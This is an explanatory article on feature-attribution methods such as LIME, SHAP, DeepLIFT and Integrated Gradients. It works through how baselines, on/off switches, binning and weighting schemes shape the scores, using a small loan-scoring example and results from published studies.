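# Feature-attribution explanations: switching features between their actual values and a baseline

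## What is a feature-attribution explanation of one prediction?

A feature-attribution explanation is a list of numbers that divides the credit or blame for one output of a machine-learning model among the parts of the input. If a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 16, the explanation assigns a number of points to each of the applicant's income, debt and type of job. LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used tools for explaining models, produce such lists by replacing parts of the input with stand-in values and recording how the output changes, so the numbers depend on which stand-in values are chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, traces many of their failures and disagreements to such choices, which users rarely see.

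A trained model can be treated here as a function f that takes an input x, which is a list of features, and returns a number f(x), the prediction. A feature is one entry in the list, such as a patient's age, the brightness of a pixel, or the count of a word. From here on, x stands for the explained input, the single case under examination. The word "score" can refer to the model's output, as in a loan score, or to an attribution score, written φ_i, which is the number that an explanation assigns to feature i.

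A model that sorts inputs into classes has one output for each class. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, explains each class separately and takes f(x) to be that class's probability. Sarpong and Commey take f to be the raw score that a network computes before converting it to a probability. Either choice works, but a feature that adds a lot to the raw score may add almost nothing to a probability already close to 100%, so readers need to know which output the numbers refer to.

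### One prediction or the whole model

The LIME paper gives the example of a model that diagnoses a patient with flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor, who already knows something about flu, can judge whether those are decent grounds for acting on this one diagnosis. A hospital deciding whether to install the model needs to know how it will behave on future patients. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses the standard terms, calling methods that explain individual predictions "local" and methods that explain a model's behaviour across a whole dataset "global".

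A local explanation can be enough to show that a model is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. When they explained its prediction for one post, the words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would not help it classify posts from elsewhere. A sensible-looking explanation of one prediction would not have shown that the classifier was reliable, because the features that matter for one input may not matter for the next.

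### A loan score

The rest of the argument is easier to follow with a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants with

f = 10 + 2I − 3D + I·J

where I is yearly income and D is debt, both in tens of thousands, and J is 1 for an applicant with a permanent job and 0 for anyone else. The applicant to keep in mind earns 40,000, owes 20,000 and has a permanent job, so I = 4, D = 2 and J = 1. The score is 10 + 8 − 6 + 4 = 16.

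Without its last term, I·J, this model would be linear, and local and global explanations would differ little. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, observe that a linear model has a single list of coefficients, which describes how each feature relates to the prediction in every case. An extra 10,000 of income would add 2 points to everybody's score. With I·J included, it adds 3 points for people with permanent jobs and 2 points for the rest. Similarly, a permanent job adds 4 points for someone who earns 40,000 but only 1 point for someone who earns 10,000. No single figure for "the importance of a permanent job" is right for both of them, though each can reasonably ask how much it added to their own score.

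### Why the question needs a second case

The applicant's income contributed between 8 and 12 of the 16 points, depending on how we credit the points that come from income and job together. The term 2I supplies 8 points, which plainly belong to income. The term I·J supplies another 4, but only because the applicant has both the income and the permanent job. Income's total is 12 if we give it those 4 points, 8 if we give them to the job, and 10 if we split them equally. A neural network has no such simple terms, so we can't read off even this much.

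The other way is to run the model again with a different income, keeping the debt and job the same, and compare the scores. With no income, the applicant would score 4, so by that comparison income contributed 12 points. Compared with an income of 30,000 (score 13), it contributed 3 points, and compared with 60,000 (score 22), it lowered the score by 6. In general, income's contribution is 3 × (4 − r), where r is the comparison income in tens of thousands. Neither the formula nor the application form specifies which r to use, so someone has to choose it before the contribution can be calculated.

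The slope, the rate at which the score rises with income at the applicant's present values, is 3. It seems to require no second income, but it describes the effect of the next 10,000 the applicant might earn, and the question was about the 40,000 already on the form. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with a one-feature model: f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so an explanation based on slopes gives the feature no credit, even though the output would have been 0 had the feature been 0.

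Some methods multiply the slope by the feature's value, which in the loan case gives 3 × 4 = 12 points for income. The comparison with an applicant who earns nothing also gave 12, because multiplying slope by value compares the input with one of all zeros, even though nobody chose that baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out this implicit comparison in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

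This reasoning is much older than machine learning. In *A System of Logic*, John Stuart Mill (1843) called it the method of difference. If two cases share every circumstance except one, and their outcomes differ, then that circumstance is the cause of the difference, or an indispensable part of the cause. Mill uses capital letters for circumstances and small letters for their effects. If B C gives b c, and adding A changes the result to a b c, then A is responsible for a. Covert and colleagues identify this as the principle behind all explanation methods that work by removing features. They note that psychologists call the same approach a subtractive counterfactual, in which one imagines what would have happened without an event. Sundararajan and colleagues connect the method to blame, since blaming a cause implicitly compares what happened with what would have happened in its absence.

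In *A System Of Logic, Ratiocinative And Inductive*, Mill applies the "except one" condition strictly. He discusses the chemist Liebig's theory that metallic poisons kill by forming a compound with the tissues that resists decomposition. One test is to give an antidote that prevents the compound from forming, such as peroxide of iron against arsenic, and victims who received one did survive. Mill considers this slightly short of proof, because an antidote has innumerable properties and might counteract the poison in some way other than by preventing the compound.

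It is easier to isolate the effect of one factor in a model than in a poisoned body. Anyone who can run f can change the income, leave the other two entries alone, and be certain that nothing else differs. But the result describes only f. It doesn't show whether income makes people repay their loans, or even how this applicant's score would change after a pay rise, because a person who earns more may also pay off debt, which would change D too. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attribution with these real-world causal effects as a major source of misreading where the stakes are high.

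### Why a feature cannot simply go missing

In Mill's scheme, the second case is B C, with A removed. But Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. The function f needs a value for every feature, so it has no output when one is missing. If the applicant's income is left blank, the formula becomes 10 + 2 × (blank) − 6 + (blank) × 1, which is not a number.

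Removing every term that contains I leaves 10 − 6 = 4, which is the score of an applicant whose income is zero. Removing the terms is therefore the same as setting income to zero. Zero is an extreme value for income and the best value a borrower can have for debt, and for J it specifies that the applicant has no permanent job. The model has no way to represent a box left blank on the application form, which a loan officer could tell apart from a zero.

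A more thorough remedy is to train a second model without income and compare its output with the first. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had done this in earlier work but gave it up in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010). Their method needs a prediction for every possible subset of the features, so retraining would take eight models for the three loan features and more than a million for twenty. Also, if permanent employees tend to earn more, a model trained without income can rely more on J to compensate. The comparison is then between two different models, but the applicant wanted to know what the original one did. A developer can also train a model from the start to handle missing features, as Covert and colleagues describe, but has to plan for this before training, and most models that people want explained already exist.

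Whoever explains the prediction must therefore choose a convention for what f should return when a feature is absent, because the model does not contain one. The simplest convention takes the missing values from another input, called the baseline and written r; many papers call it the reference. In the loan example, the baseline might be an applicant with no income and no debt, one with average figures, or a particular person who got the loan, and these give different attribution scores for the same 16 points. Other conventions average the output over many possible incomes. Sarpong and Commey state that every additive method, meaning one whose scores add up to the change it explains, needs a point of reference, even if that point is left implicit.

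### Where the methods came from

By 2008, there were general methods for explaining single predictions, which worked by ignoring one feature at a time. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed how this can fail with the expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so both values appear irrelevant and neither gets any credit. Their own method considers every combination of known and unknown features and divides the change in the prediction using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group of players earns together. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits them with introducing the Shapley value for this purpose. They measured the change from the prediction expected when no feature is known. Their opening example uses a simpler method made for one type of model, but has a similar starting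 point. A Titanic passenger's predicted chance of survival is 67%, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Her sex accounts for the increase, while her third-class ticket lowers the prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) followed in 2016 with a different approach, which approximates any model near one input with another model simple enough to read.

Two methods for neural networks, first described in 2016 and presented again in 2017 papers, made the comparison with a baseline explicit. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, explains the difference between a network's output and its output at a reference input, which the user chooses by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, included the baseline in their definition of an attribution. They objected that DeepLIFT can give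 different scores to two networks that compute the same function, and Shrikumar and colleagues thought Integrated Gradients could be highly misleading, but both groups agreed that a baseline was needed. Also in 2017, Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which grew out of their 2016 paper. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, DeepLIFT and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's approach but not Integrated Gradients, fit one definition. Under that definition, each feature is either on, with the value it has in the explained input, or off, and the explanation consists of a starting value plus one number for each feature that is on.

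## How is an input turned into a set of on/off switches?

Lundberg and Lee found a common scheme behind the six methods. It records which parts of an input are on (1) and which are off (0) in a row of M numbers, the switch vector z. The loan model takes income as an amount of money, not as a 1 or 0, so the scheme uses a mapping, h_x, to turn any switch vector back into an input the model accepts. The result, h_x(z), is a masked input, with some parts from x and the rest from the baseline r.

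For the loan applicant, x is (4, 2, 1): income 4, debt 2, permanent job. Take as the baseline a person who earns 30,000, owes 10,000 and has no permanent job, so r = (3, 1, 0). The mapping then works entry by entry:

h_x(z)_i = x_i if z_i = 1, and r_i if z_i = 0.

The switch vector (1, 0, 1) gives the masked input (4, 1, 1), which scores 10 + 8 − 3 + 4 = 19. Switching income off and the other two on gives (3, 2, 1), which scores 13. With three switches there are 2³ = 8 masked inputs, from the baseline at (0, 0, 0) to the real applicant at (1, 1, 1).

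The explained input always becomes a row of ones, since every part of it has its actual value. This is true for every applicant, so the ones alone can't distinguish a person who earns 40,000 from a millionaire. The mapping h_x can still turn (1, 1, 1) into exactly (4, 2, 1) because, as Lundberg and Lee explain, it is specific to x. It contains the applicant's income, debt and job, and the switches only select which of these to keep. A second applicant needs a second mapping, under which (1, 0, 1) produces a different masked input. "Income on" might mean 40,000 in one explanation and 90,000 in the next, so comparing two people's income scores takes some care.

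Ribeiro and colleagues adopted switches because people need to understand the units of an explanation and often can't understand the units a model works with. A text classifier may represent each word as a long list of numbers, and an image classifier receives three colour values per pixel. One switch can control many of these numbers. A colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. If we divide it into 40 equal patches, each switch controls about 4,900 numbers, and all the pixels in a patch normally share one attribution score.

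### Words and image patches

In text, a switch usually stands for a word. LIME treats a text as a bag of words, a record of which words occur that ignores their order. For a classifier that works from word counts, h_x keeps a word's original count when its switch is on and sets the count to zero when it is off. A review that contains "terrible" three times has one switch for all three. ELI5, another Python library for explaining models, lets the user choose whether to remove every instance of a word or only one, and whether to delete the word or replace it with a placeholder that preserves the text's length. If one "terrible" is enough to make the classifier call the review negative, removing a single instance leaves the classification negative, while removing all three may change it.

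Words are the easiest parts to switch off. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, point out that text classifiers accept inputs of different lengths, so a word can actually be removed, unlike a pixel or, in most models, a table column.

Changing a single pixel rarely affects the prediction, so LIME divides a picture into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and gives each patch a switch. When the switch is off, filler, often a flat colour, covers the patch. SLIC, a common algorithm for drawing the boundaries, starts with a set number of centres, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre in colour and position, recalculates the centres, and repeats until the patches stop changing much. It uses no information about what the picture shows, so a patch may include half of a dog's ear and some of the carpet behind it. According to LIME's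 documentation, users can supply their own segmentation function. If they don't set a random seed, the software picks one for the segmentation algorithm, so two runs on the same picture may have different switches.

### Table columns

The loan example uses the simplest scheme for a table, in which each column has either its actual value or a stand-in. LIME's software uses a different scheme by default, which is easy to overlook because the output still looks like one number per column.

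*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how LIME does this for tabular data. LIME takes a dataset and splits each numerical column into four ranges, or bins, with a quarter of the rows in each. To make a trial input, it picks one of the four bins at random for each column, then draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The column's switch is 1 if the chosen bin contains the explained input's value, and 0 otherwise. For a column of categories, such as type of job, the switch is 1 when the trial input has the same category as the explained input.

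Suppose the income boundaries are 20,000, 35,000 and 50,000. For the applicant who earns 40,000, "on" now means an income between 35,000 and 50,000, and "off" means any income outside that range. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) describe the resulting question as whether a value within this range raises or lowers the prediction, compared with a value outside it. That question is reasonable, but it differs from comparing 40,000 with a chosen baseline.

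The "off" setting groups poorer and richer people together, so a feature that the model uses can look irrelevant. Suppose the incomes that LIME draws average 10,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 80,000 in the four bins, and the third bin is "on". The three "off" bins together also average 40,000. Garreau and von Luxburg show that when all trials count equally, their formula for LIME's scores reduces to the average output with the switch on minus the average output with the switch off. This difference is zero for income, so the explanation would list income as irrelevant even though the loan model adds 3 points for every 10,000 that a permanent employee earns.

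They also prove that, apart from sampling noise, the explanation depends only on which bins the explained input falls into. Two permanent employees who earn 36,000 and 49,000, and whose debts fall into the same bin, get the same explanation, although the income difference alone changes the model's output by 3.9 points. Someone who earns 51,000 falls into a different income bin and may get a completely different explanation. The stability within a bin is pleasant for the user, but it comes from discarding information, not from the model.

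### Why binning cannot be undone

With words or image patches, once the filler is fixed, each switch vector corresponds to exactly one masked input. Binning breaks this correspondence because many incomes fall into one bin, and three of the four bins then become the same 0. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, an earlier version of their analysis, Sokol and Flach (2020) trace two sources of randomness to these steps. To turn a 0 back into an income, LIME has to choose one of the other bins at random and then draw a number from it. A 1 determines the bin, but LIME still has to draw the number. A row of ones therefore produces an applicant whose income, debt and job fall in the same categories as x's, rather than x itself. LIME's software does include x, but only once, as the first trial.

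Repeated explanations of the same prediction can therefore differ, though more trials reduce the variation. For tables, Sokol and colleagues recommend avoiding the backward step by first drawing complete rows of realistic values and then working out their switches. The sampling method must then keep the rows close to the explained input, which the switches would otherwise do implicitly.

An on/off switch also can't distinguish between the bins that don't contain the explained input. Sokol and Flach give an example with two classes, red and green, and a column divided into four bins that follow the model's boundary well. The explained input lies in one bin, and of the other three, the model assigns one to red and two to green. All three become "off", so the data for the explanation doesn't distinguish the red bin from the green ones.

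They then work out what determines the scores from fitting a linear model to such switches, a procedure the next section describes. The scores depend on how many trial inputs fall into the relevant groups of bins and on the model's average output there. Whether the bins follow the model's boundary hardly matters. In their example, adding six well-placed data points can make a set of bins that follows the boundary and a set that ignores it produce identical explanations. Anyone who controls the trial inputs could therefore steer the explanation. LIME's default sampling limits this by choosing the bins evenly, but the user supplies the dataset that sets the bins' boundaries, and Garreau and von Luxburg note that it need not be the model's training data.

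Sokol and Flach conclude that using more than three bins per column doesn't necessarily help, because the boundaries that matter most are the two on either side of the explained value. They prefer to choose the boundaries with a decision tree, which splits the data where the split best separates different outcomes. Quartile boundaries don't depend on outcomes. On four public datasets (wine, breast cancer, Boston house prices and diabetes), they measured how uniform the outcomes were within each region. A tree with 80 regions did better than quartile binning with 441 on the house prices, and a tree with 224 regions did better than quartile binning with 428 on diabetes. The experiment used true outcomes in place of a model's predictions, so it supports trees as a way of finding regions but doesn't test an explanation of any model. A tree's regions also combine conditions on several columns,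 so using trees may mean losing the convenience of one number per column.

### What the switches cannot express

A switch has no halfway position, so with a single baseline the eight masked inputs of the loan example contain only two incomes, 30,000 and 40,000. A second model could give the same scores at those two incomes but jump suddenly at 35,000, where the original rises steadily. Both models would then give every masked input the same score, so their attribution scores would also be the same. The difference matters to the applicant, because under the second model an extra 5,000 of income might not change the score. More generally, an explanation built on M switches is the same for any two models that give the same scores on the 2^M masked inputs, even if they differ on other inputs.

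Word order causes a similar problem. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have the same bag of words, so they have the same three switches. A classifier that takes account of order may treat them very differently, but no setting of the switches swaps "good" and "bad", so no score can measure what the order contributed. Sokol and Flach suggest giving groups of neighbouring words, such as "not bad", their own switches, but this captures order only within each group.

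Words that are not in the text have no switch. If a spam filter passes an email partly because it doesn't mention a prize, the explanation can only divide the credit among the words that are there.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this kind for images. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no pattern of present and absent superpixels can explain the label, because the tint is in every patch and covering one leaves it in all the rest. Someone who suspected the tint could define a switch that changes the whole photograph to ordinary colour, which would probably reveal the cause. But they would have to suspect it beforehand, because switching patches on and off wouldn't show that the colour of the whole picture matters.

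### How much the choice of patches matters

Researchers tend to compare explanation methods by name, such as LIME against SHAP, although each method involves a series of choices. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) recombined these choices into more than 300 versions and tested them on 1,000 photographs and three image classifiers. They graded each explanation by gradually covering the picture, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and measuring how much longer the prediction lasted in the first case.

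With a plain 7 × 7 grid of patches, the average grades of four scoring methods (LIME, SHAP, RISE and PDA) ranged from 14.6% to 15.8%. With about 49 SLIC patches, they ranged from 17.1% to 18.0%, so even the lowest-graded method with SLIC did better than the best with the grid. The gains are modest, and Pihlgren and Främling admit that nobody knows whether a better grade means a more useful explanation for a person. Still, if LIME and SHAP are compared using different patches, any difference in their results may come from the patches rather than the methods.

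Smaller patches have a drawback in some versions of LIME, which fill a patch with its own average colour to hide it. A small patch is often nearly one colour already, so filling it changes little. Sokol and Flach divided photographs into 5 to 40 patches and found that this filler hid less from the classifier as the patches shrank.

SLIC's advantage over a grid also depends on the kind of picture. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (September 2026), Telnoff, Boros and colleagues studied scanned pages, where meaning comes more from text blocks and layout than from areas of similar colour. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 320,000 pages from RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents in 16 categories. They then used LIME, with black as the filler, to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the classifier often confused.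 They varied only the patches, using superpixels from SLIC or a similar algorithm called Quickshift, regular grids, or boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the writing.

| Patches | Agreement between runs | Fit of the linear model (R²) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
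| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one patch | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between explanations of the same page from repeated runs, where 1 means every run ranked the patches in the same order. Insertion uncovers the patches of a masked page from most to least important and records the classifier's confidence along the way. Deletion covers the patches in the same order.

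Telnoff and colleagues attribute the good results for text boxes to patches that match the structure of a document. This is probably part of the reason, but the most consistent explanations came from a 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the text. The grid has only 16 switches, and 16 numbers are easier to estimate reliably than several hundred. Cutting the space around the text boxes into finer and finer grids made the agreement steadily worse, which also suggests that the number of switches matters. The insertion and deletion results need some caution too. Giving the rest of the page its own switch reduced the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179. A likely reason is that with text boxes only, the rest of the page always stays visible, which makes the masked pages easier to classify.

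The study's most practical result concerns a known flaw in RVL-CDIP, where many pages carry identification codes that differ by category. Earlier research found that classifiers rely on these codes instead of the document's content. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. On 15 of them, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important patch. With SLIC patches, the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and in one case it ranked 71st, well below where a reader would probably stop looking. The code is small, and SLIC tends to merge it with the blank paper around it. Because the comparison includes only pages where text boxes ranked the code first, it can't show how often SLIC might find a code that text boxes miss.

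## How do on/off trials become one score per feature?

With three features, the loan applicant has eight masked inputs and so eight outputs, but an explanation contains only three scores and a starting value. Lundberg and Lee define an additive explanation as a formula of the form

g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1 z_1 + φ_2 z_2 + … + φ_M z_M.

The base value φ_0 is the formula's output when every switch is off, and each feature that is on adds its attribution score φ_i. Income adds the same number of points whether the job switch is on or off, because the formula has no term for the two together. This makes the explanation easy to read, but the loan model does have such a term, so no choice of scores can match all eight of its outputs.

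The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in set S are on. With a single baseline, v(S) is f(h_x(z)), where z has a 1 for each feature in S and a 0 for the rest. The arithmetic is simplest with the baseline (0, 0, 0), an applicant with no income, no debt and no permanent job.

| Switched on | z | Masked input (I, D, J) | Calculation | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 |
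| Income | (1, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 10 + 8 | 18 |
| Debt | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 10 − 6 | 4 |
| Job | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 10 | 10 |
| Income, debt | (1, 1, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | 10 + 8 − 6 | 12 |
| Income, job | (1, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 1) | 10 + 8 + 4 | 22 |
| Debt, job | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | 10 − 6 | 4 |
| All three | (1, 1, 1) | (4, 2, 1) | 10 + 8 − 6 + 4 | 16 |

The baseline scores 10 and the applicant scores 16, so the attribution scores should account for a gap of 6 points.

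### Switching off one feature at a time

The way to get scores with the least computation is to start from the real applicant, switch off one feature at a time, and record how far the output falls. Income gets 16 − 4 = 12, debt gets 16 − 22 = −6, and the job gets 16 − 12 = 4. This takes only M + 1 trials for M features. Occlusion, which covers one region of a picture at a time, works the same way.

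Each of these numbers correctly describes one change to the input, but they add up to 10, not 6. Income and job jointly contribute 4 points, and switching off either one removes all 4, so the sum counts them twice. Starting from the baseline and switching on one feature at a time gives income 8, debt −6 and job 0. These add up to only 2 because the 4 joint points are left out.

### Averaging over every order

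Suppose we start at the baseline and switch on all three features one after another, crediting each with the change it produces. The scores always add up to 6, but the individual scores depend on the order.

| Order | Income | Debt | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, job | 8 | −6 | 4 |
| Income, job, debt | 8 | −6 | 4 |
| Debt, income, job | 8 | −6 | 4 |
| Debt, job, income | 12 | −6 | 0 |
| Job, income, debt | 12 | −6 | 0 |
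| Job, debt, income | 12 | −6 | 0 |
| **Average** | **10** | **−6** | **2** |

The 4 joint points go to income or job, whichever comes later in the order. The Shapley value averages over all orders, so income and job each get 2 of those points. Every row adds up to 6, so the averages also add up to 6.

Writing out every order soon becomes impractical, since ten features have 3,628,800 of them. Many orders repeat the same comparison, though, and the usual formula groups them:

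φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change from switching on i when S is already on. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of M! orders altogether.

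For income, the four possible sets give:

- nothing on yet: 1/3 × (18 − 10) = 8/3
- debt on: 1/6 × (12 − 4) = 4/3
- job on: 1/6 × (22 − 10) = 2
- debt and job on: 1/3 × (16 − 4) = 4

These add up to 10, as before. The averaging rule splits the joint points equally between income and job, though nothing in the loan model requires equal shares. Lundberg and Lee prefer the rule because, once the mapping is fixed, it is the only additive method with three properties they consider desirable.

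### LIME's weighted regression

LIME uses regression to fit the additive formula to the trials, as one would fit a line to data. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the procedure for text and images as follows.

1. Draw random switch vectors. For each one, LIME picks how many features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones.
2. Build the masked inputs and run the model on them.
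3. Give each trial a weight that shrinks with its distance from the explained input. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Choose the scores that minimise the sum of π(z) × [f(h_x(z)) − g(z)]², so that errors on nearby trials cost the most.

They also limit the explanation to K features, because few people can make sense of hundreds of scores. Finding the best K directly would take too long, so they use Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large scores and pushes many to exactly zero. They relax the penalty until K features have nonzero scores, then refit those K without the penalty. With K = 2, the loan explanation would most likely keep income and debt and leave out the job, even though the applicant would lose 4 points without it.

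The weights may do little to make the explanation local, which is their purpose. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, studied LIME's image software, which uses a simpler sampling scheme than the LIME paper and flips a fair coin for each patch. In a picture with 100 patches, about 96% of the trials then keep between 40 and 60 of them. At the default kernel width of 0.25, those trials get weights from about 0.34 to 0.67, so the explanation is mostly based on versions of the picture with about half the patches missing.

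We can apply the same weights to the eight loan trials. This example shows only what the regression does, because LIME's table software would sort income into bins first. The real applicant has a weight of 1, trials with two features on have 0.76, trials with one on have 0.24, and the baseline has almost none. Without a sparsity limit, the best fit has a base value of 7.5 and gives 11.1 to income, −6.0 to debt and 3.1 to the job. The fitted base value is 2.5 points below the baseline's actual score because the baseline has so little weight that an error there barely affects the fit.

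Covert and colleagues show that changing the weights is enough to turn this regression into several other methods. In the loan example, the results are:

| Trials and weights | φ_0 | Income | Debt | Job | Total with all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant, and trials with one feature off | 6 | 12 | −6 | 4 | 16 |
| Baseline, and trials with one feature on | 10 | 8 | −6 | 0 | 12 |
| All eight, LIME's image weights | 7.5 | 11.1 | −6.0 | 3.1 | 15.7 |
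| All eight, equal weights | 9 | 10 | −6 | 2 | 15 |
| All eight, Shapley kernel | 10 | 10 | −6 | 2 | 16 |

The first two rows reproduce the scores from switching single features off or on. Each of those explanations matches six of the eight outputs exactly, but one gives the wrong output for the baseline and the other for the applicant. LIME's scores fall between the first row and the last because it gives more weight to trials close to the applicant.

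Equal weights produce the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over all sets of other features instead of all orders. For the loan model, it equals the Shapley value because no interaction involves more than two features. If a model added 6 points only when all three features were on, the Shapley value would give each feature 2 points. The Banzhaf value would give each 1.5, leaving 1.5 of the 6 points unassigned.

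### The weights that return Shapley values

The last row of the table uses a weighting called the Shapley kernel:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) × |z| × (M − |z|) ],

where |z| is the number of switches that are on and C(M, |z|) is the number of ways to choose that many from M. Lundberg and Lee proved that regression with these weights and no sparsity penalty returns the Shapley values exactly, and named the resulting method Kernel SHAP. They found while writing the paper that economists had an equivalent result. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, credit it to a 1988 paper by Charnes and co-authors.

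The formula divides by zero when every switch is off (|z| = 0) or every switch is on (M − |z| = 0), so those two trials have infinite weight. Any error on them would make the total weighted error infinite, so the explanation has to match them exactly. This means φ_0 must equal v(∅), the output with every switch off, and the scores must add up to f(x) − v(∅). Software can't work with infinite weights, so it imposes these two equations as fixed constraints and fits the scores to the remaining trials, as Sarpong and Commey explain.

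In the loan example, the constraints are φ_0 = 10 and φ_I + φ_D + φ_J = 6. The other six trials each have weight 1/3. With scores of 10, −6 and 2, the formula matches two of these trials and misses the other four by 2 points each, for a total squared error of 16. Moving one point from the job to income still satisfies both constraints but gives two errors of 3 and two of 1, which raises the total to 20. No scores that meet the constraints have a total below 16.

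With more features, the weights differ a lot. In a ten-feature model, a trial with either one or nine features on weighs 70 times as much as a trial with five on. These trials show most clearly what one feature does, either by itself or on top of nearly everything else. LIME's weights keep falling as more features are switched off, so what a feature does on its own has little influence on its fit.

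### What image LIME converges to

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the values that LIME's scores approach as the number of trials grows. Their guarantee gives little guidance on how many trials are enough, because the required number contains a factor of e^(4/ν²). At the default width, ν = 0.25, this factor is e^64, or about 6 × 10^27, while the software runs 1,000 trials. They acknowledge that the bound is poor for narrow kernels or many patches.

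The full expression for the limit is long, but when the kernel is so wide that all trials count equally, it reduces to the same on-minus-off comparison as for tables. Because each patch is on in half the trials, we can write the score of patch j as

φ_j = 2 × ( average output when patch j is on − average output over all trials ).

The loan numbers satisfy this formula too. The average is 17 across the four trials with income switched on and 12 across all eight trials, so income gets a score of 2 × (17 − 12) = 10.

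The replacement colour doesn't appear separately in this formula, but every masked picture contains it, so it affects both averages. It becomes visible if the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each pixel value x_u by a coefficient λ_u and adds up the results. For such a model, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the limit, for any kernel width, is

φ_j = Σ λ_u (x_u − r_u), summed over the pixels u in patch j,

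where r_u is the pixel's replacement value. Suppose that a patch has four pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, and the model simply adds up brightness, so every λ_u is 1. If black (0) replaces the patch, its score is 3.2. With white (1), the score is −0.8. By default, LIME fills a patch with its own average colour, here 0.8, and the score is exactly 0. The default would give every patch in every picture a score of zero for this model, although the model responds to nothing except brightness.

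Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels in a certain shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a score of 1, as it should. If the shape crosses p patches, a wide kernel with black as the replacement gives each of them about 1/2^(p−1). They find this reasonable, because the relevant patches share the credit equally and the others get none. But the total shrinks as p grows. For example, five patches get 1/16 each, or 5/16 together, even though hiding the shape lowers the output by 1. The Shapley value would give each of them 1/5.

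For smooth models, LIME and Integrated Gradients tend to rank the same image patches highest when Integrated Gradients uses LIME's replacement image as its baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui measured the overlap between the two methods' top-five lists, where 1 means identical lists and random choice would give about 0.05. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, but only 0.35 for InceptionV3, a much larger image classifier.

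### Methods that work backwards through a network

DeepLIFT produces an additive explanation without running on/off trials. It runs a neural network on the input being explained and on the baseline, then works back from the output, dividing each unit's change in activation among the units that feed into it. The contributions to each unit must add up to that unit's change, a rule Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta. The feature scores therefore add up to f(x) − f(r), and the base value is f(r).

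DeepLIFT's scores don't always equal Shapley values. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both. The network subtracts the second input from the first, replaces a negative result with zero, and subtracts that result from the first input. For inputs of 5 and 3, it computes 5 − 3 = 2 and then 5 − 2 = 3. DeepLIFT's simpler rule, Rescale, splits the intermediate 2 into 5 from the first input and −3 from the second. The first input's score is then 5 − 5 = 0, and the second's is 0 − (−3) = 3. The Shapley value is 1.5 for each input, because the output stays at zero unless both are on. Shrikumar and colleagues added another rule, RevealCancel, to approximate Shapley values better in cases like this.

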